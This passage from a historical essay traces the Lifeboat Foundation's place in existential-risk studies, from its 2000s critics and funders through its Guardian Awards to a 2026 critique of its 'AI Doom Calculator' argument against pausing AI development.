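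Still, he was not hiding much. The mission statement mentions space colonies, and the Lifeboat Foundation argued for them openly in its FAQ, where it claimed that Earth would need six million times as much security as a colony to be equally safe. (This is roughly the ratio of the world's population at the time to the 1,000 residents of an Ark.)

Loosemore's talk of an attack on scientists is exaggerated. In the same FAQ, the foundation says that slowing down dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, so it would do everything it could to speed up defensive ones. It did want limits on publishing some research, such as the genetic recipe for the 1918 flu virus, but many scientists would have agreed with that.

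Klien does not seem to have answered any of these critics in public. The foundation came closest to a reply in 2011, when it claimed that its members did more than advise. This addresses the charge that the boards did nothing, but not the essay or Geller's seat. One LessWrong reader reported giving up on the foundation's blog after it began removing the reader's comments.

On 21 August 2007, eight days after the essay appeared, Patri Friedman wrote that he had already turned down a seat on Lifeboat's Scientific Advisory Board because its founder, Klien, had a bad reputation. He was commenting on Econlib's post about Lifeboat's list of technologies, and said the foundation had offered him the seat because of his work on floating cities. He would have suited the board unusually well, since Klien had once tried to build a floating city himself. Friedman was relying on another person's account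 of Klien, so his comment is not evidence of anything Klien had done.

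## 2013 to 2026: the field grows and Lifeboat stays outside it

While critics argued about Klien's boards, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker and a large potential donor, was reviewing the whole field. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) lists seven organisations that worked on such risks as a group, rather than on a single danger such as nuclear war: the Lifeboat Foundation, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Global Challenges Foundation.

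This survey is the best evidence that informed people counted Lifeboat as part of the field, but it is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy called its investigation "rather cursory" and relied mainly on two conversations in the autumn of 2013. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, listed Lifeboat among the organisations working across several risks. Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, did not list it among those that identified themselves with existential risk. Lifeboat's inclusion in the survey therefore seems to be based on what Baum said.

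Shulman's omission of Lifeboat may not have been a judgement on it. He and Baum were both giving examples, and they were describing slightly different groups. Baum left out MIRI, one of the two largest organisations in the survey, perhaps because it worked only on AI. Shulman also left out the Global Challenges Foundation.

Open Philanthropy put the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1.1 million a year each, roughly 22 times Lifeboat's revenue in 2011. The Oxford institute had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. The field's organisations together spent only a few million dollars a year, so Lifeboat was a very small part of a small field. But a group could be small and still be counted, since Baum and Shulman both named the Cambridge centre, which had one employee, shared with Oxford.

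Baum also said that experts generally thought grain stores or bunkers on Earth would probably protect humanity more cheaply than settlements in space, Lifeboat's oldest idea, for at least some decades and possibly far longer. Lifeboat had a bunker programme, but Klien had founded the organisation to build Arks. Shulman did expect space settlement to make civilisation safer eventually, because no single disaster could easily reach people so far apart.

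### A history of the field without Lifeboat

Ten years after the survey, Beard and Torres did not mention Lifeboat in their history of existential risk studies, even in the notes. The history extends beyond academic work to Mary Shelley's novels, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*, Joy's magazine article and the blogs around which later movements formed, so an early website about human extinction would have fitted in.

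Beard and Torres divide the field into three overlapping "waves". The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and drew on transhumanism and on utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Its researchers sorted risks by cause, traced how each cause might lead to catastrophe and looked for a point where that process could be stopped.

The second wave came from effective altruism, a movement that grew from about 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members became longtermists, who give great weight to the far future because most of the people who will ever live may live then. They compared problems by how important, neglected and tractable each was, and many concluded that AI deserved priority. They also brought much more money into the field.

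Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to the weaknesses of whole societies. They think a fairly small shock could destroy an already fragile civilisation, so studying asteroids or viruses one at a time is not enough. Many also reject the idea that the point of preventing extinction is to maximise future value.

Lifeboat belongs in the first wave because it had a transhumanist mission and a separate programme for each cause of disaster. Beard and Torres point out that this cause-by-cause method works only when a disaster has few possible causes and the links between them are simple enough to engineer a solution. Lifeboat never had the means to find out whether the threats it worked on met these conditions.

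Lifeboat wanted defences and refuges together, which put it ahead of some better-known people. According to Beard and Torres, the scientists who warned about their own fields often opposed measures to make people less vulnerable, such as civil defence, partly because they doubted that these would work. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg set out a fuller version of the combined approach, with three layers of protection: preventing a disaster, stopping it from becoming global, and surviving the worst of it. Lifeboat's division into shields and preservers was a rough forerunner, though there is no sign that the three drew on it. Sandberg had been making a similar point since 2002, when he commented on Klien's plans.

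In another small case, Lifeboat was early to distinguish deliberate from accidental destruction, but it can't claim this idea either. Beard and Torres believe that Rees introduced the distinction, as "terror" and "error", in his 2003 book. Lifeboat's website had warned of both evil and clumsy people a year before, but Bostrom's paper, which he first drafted in 2001, also separates accidents from deliberate acts.

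The omission is easy to understand, because Beard and Torres were writing about definitions, values and methods, and Lifeboat had mostly relayed other people's. A history of how the public first heard about existential risk might cover Lifeboat in more detail.

### Supporters who built elsewhere

Some of the people who built the later field knew Lifeboat well, most importantly Tallinn. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2012 Guardian Award* states that he had been on its advisory board, and among its ten largest donors, since 2007. He became one of the Singularity Institute's ten largest donors only in 2010. By the time of the award, he was setting up the Cambridge centre with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price.

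These dates make Tallinn the most likely example of a leading figure whom Lifeboat brought into the field, but they are not enough to show that it did. The award notice doesn't explain how he became interested in the subject, and he doesn't seem to have credited Lifeboat. He also may not have had to give much to be one of its ten largest donors, since the foundation was receiving about $28,000 a year.

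Tallinn's later giving was much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants recommended for him to fund, including $165,000 and $79,000 for two projects at the Agent Foundations Field Network, a research group. Each of these grants is larger than Lifeboat's total revenue in 2011.

Bostrom also has a place on Lifeboat's boards, but he did his institutional work at Oxford. Lifeboat admired that work, and gave its 2007 Guardian Award to James Martin for the Future of Humanity Institute's research on catastrophic risks (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007). Martin had given Oxford $100 million in 2005, an amount Lifeboat would have needed more than 3,000 years to raise at its rate of income.

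### Why Lifeboat did not grow with the field

A university affiliation would have helped Lifeboat. Baum told Open Philanthropy that the founders of the Cambridge centre were using their influence and "the Cambridge brand" to bring important people together and attract attention. Lifeboat listed important people on a web page, but it had no university behind it. MIRI, however, had a budget of over a million dollars without a university.

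The lack of a large funder is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show why potential funders decided against supporting Lifeboat. Tallinn knew the foundation from the inside and had the money. Reputation may have played a part. By 2011, people who planned to give to existential-risk charities had heard the complaint that Lifeboat was only a list of names. But donors supported MIRI even though many outsiders found its ideas just as strange, and no major funder seems to have publicly explained why it didn't fund Lifeboat.

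Lifeboat's breadth was probably a more serious problem. By 2012 it listed dozens of threats, including the eventual death of the Sun. An effective altruist comparing charities would have asked which threat took priority and what another $10,000 would achieve, and Lifeboat had no good answer. Few groups did. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not understand well how extra money in this field would reduce risk. The Future of Humanity Institute also studied many risks, but donors could judge it by the papers its researchers published.

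The lack of paid researchers probably hurt Lifeboat the most, since it made the other problems harder to solve. With a dozen staff, the Oxford institute could produce work, use it to win grants and hire more people. Shulman said, however, that academic grants often pulled its research towards the funders' interests, and that applying for them took a lot of time. Lifeboat, by contrast, depended on volunteers and could not assure a donor that any of them would finish a project.

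The Future of Life Institute is the most useful comparison because it was not an academic department either. Tallinn and others founded it in 2014, and, like Lifeboat, it drew attention to its cause through famous supporters. In January 2015 one of them, Elon Musk, gave it $10 million, which it distributed to scientists working on AI safety. Lifeboat had given Musk its 2014 Guardian Award, partly for his warnings about AI, but no comparable gift seems to have followed.

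Buterin, another of Lifeboat's contacts, made an even larger difference to the institute. He had been on Lifeboat's New Money Systems Board, and in 2021 he gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Lifeboat had therefore met some of the field's major donors, in some cases years before their major gifts, but it did not give them a project they wanted to fund on that scale.

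The Future of Life Institute now concentrates on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. Its grants have supported CARMA, a research and advocacy group focused on AI risks, and a faith-based initiative in Utah that considers what AI means for religion. Some of these projects are as eclectic as anything on Lifeboat's website, but each grant pays a named group for a stated purpose. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now examine leading AI companies' models.

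The institute also had lucky timing. It opened when effective altruists were already giving money to the subject and AI was improving quickly, whereas Lifeboat had to start with almost no audience. This helps to explain Lifeboat's slow start, but not why it still did not become a research organisation or a significant grant-maker after 2014, when the audience and the money were there.

### Books, awards and the present programmes

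Lifeboat turned partly to publishing. Its anthology *Visions of the Future* (2015) combined science fiction with essays on subjects such as artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel and longer lives. The Financial Times reviewed it, so it probably reached people who would never have read a proposal for NanoShield. Bentham, who had sharply criticised the foundation, reviewed it for the transhumanist magazine *H+*. In 2018 Lifeboat paid for small classroom-built experiments to fly on a high-altitude glider, which was a practical use of a modest sum but had little to do with preventing extinction.

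The foundation has continued to present its Guardian Award, and some of its choices have been good. It honoured Rees in 2004, and Tallinn while the Cambridge centre was still a plan. The 2022 award is harder to defend on Lifeboat's own terms. *Lifeboat Foundation Guardian Award 2022 shared by Glenn and Zelenskyy* (The Millennium Project, 2023) reports that Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, won for defending the world against existential risks, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, for defending against "country existential risks". A threat to one country's existence is very serious, but Bostrom had defined existential risk to exclude disasters on that scale.

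The Lifeboat Foundation's *2023 Guardian Award* went to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever for their concern about AI safety. The 2024 winners were Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing method CRISPR, and Steve Mann, who promotes "sousveillance", the monitoring of events by ordinary citizens instead of the authorities. In its announcement, *2024 Guardian Award Winners bring Sousveillance and Ethical Gene Editing to Humanity*, the foundation remarked that Hinton had won a Nobel Prize within a year of "our prestigious award". The Nobel was for his work on neural networks, and Lifeboat's award could not have influenced it. As with its advisory boards, Lifeboat benefited more from the association than the winner did.

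On 4 December 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) named the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom it credits with coining the term "AI safety", as its 2025 award winner. It quoted his estimate of a 99.9% chance that AI could lead to human extinction within a hundred years. It does not seem to have announced a 2026 winner by 5 December 2026.

The advisory boards have nearly doubled since late 2011, from 1,600 members to more than 3,000. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation listed 12 current programmes on its home page, down from 26 in 2011. Two of the 12 have only a loose connection with extinction: LifePreserver offers advice on slowing ageing, and ScientificFreedomShield objects to rules that burden scientists. Some of the text is very old, and the NanoShield entry still calls Bill Frist the Senate majority leader, a post he left in January 2007.

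On the same page, the Lifeboat Foundation, which had 3,000 advisers, advertised for a headquarters supervisor. Its president would train the supervisor near Austin, Texas, and the work would include everything from financial paperwork to cleaning. The advertisement asked for "follow through" and a strong interest in safeguarding humanity.

### The case against a pause

In 2026 Lifeboat published its newest work, *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, credited to Grok 4.2, an AI model, and Sean Hastings. The title reverses that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods.

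The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, a web page that accompanies the book, compares a pause in AI development with open development. It covers five dangers: superintelligence with harmful goals, nuclear war, gray goo, experiments in particle physics, and engineered viruses. For each policy, it multiplies together the chances of surviving each danger and subtracts the product from 100% to get the chance of doom. With its default figures, that chance is 99.87% under a pause and 17.6% under open development.

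The difference comes mainly from how the calculator models a pause. It assumes that development would continue in 12 secret laboratories, that each would have a 38% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that everyone survives only if all 12 avoid one. The chance of that is 0.62 to the 12th power, or about 0.3%. Under open development, the risk for each laboratory is only 8%, and laboratories share what they learn, so one laboratory's success protects people from the others' failures.

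A pause might instead stop most of the laboratories. The calculation also treats their failures as independent, although laboratories using similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Even if all 12 continued in secret, using the 8% figure for them too would reduce the calculated risk from superintelligence from 99.7% to about 63%. Users can change these numbers or select a set of assumptions attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares. If they choose fewer than 10 laboratories under a pause, the Lifeboat Foundation warns that it considers this "very unrealistic".

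The other four dangers also count heavily against a pause, because the calculator assumes that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent most of them if it arrived in time. With the default figures, the chance of doom would still be 59% even if a pause removed every risk from AI. Those figures include a 15% chance from gray goo and 9% from physics experiments, two of the fears on Lifeboat's first website. The arithmetic is sounder than in the foundation's 2002 estimates, but Grok chose the default figures, and different ones could reverse the result.

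Lifeboat's opposition to a pause fits its older view that slowing a dangerous technology is usually not feasible, but is harder to reconcile with its latest award, which went to Yampolskiy. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and Lifeboat mentioned this among his achievements. Less than a year later, it was telling readers that a pause would almost certainly kill them.
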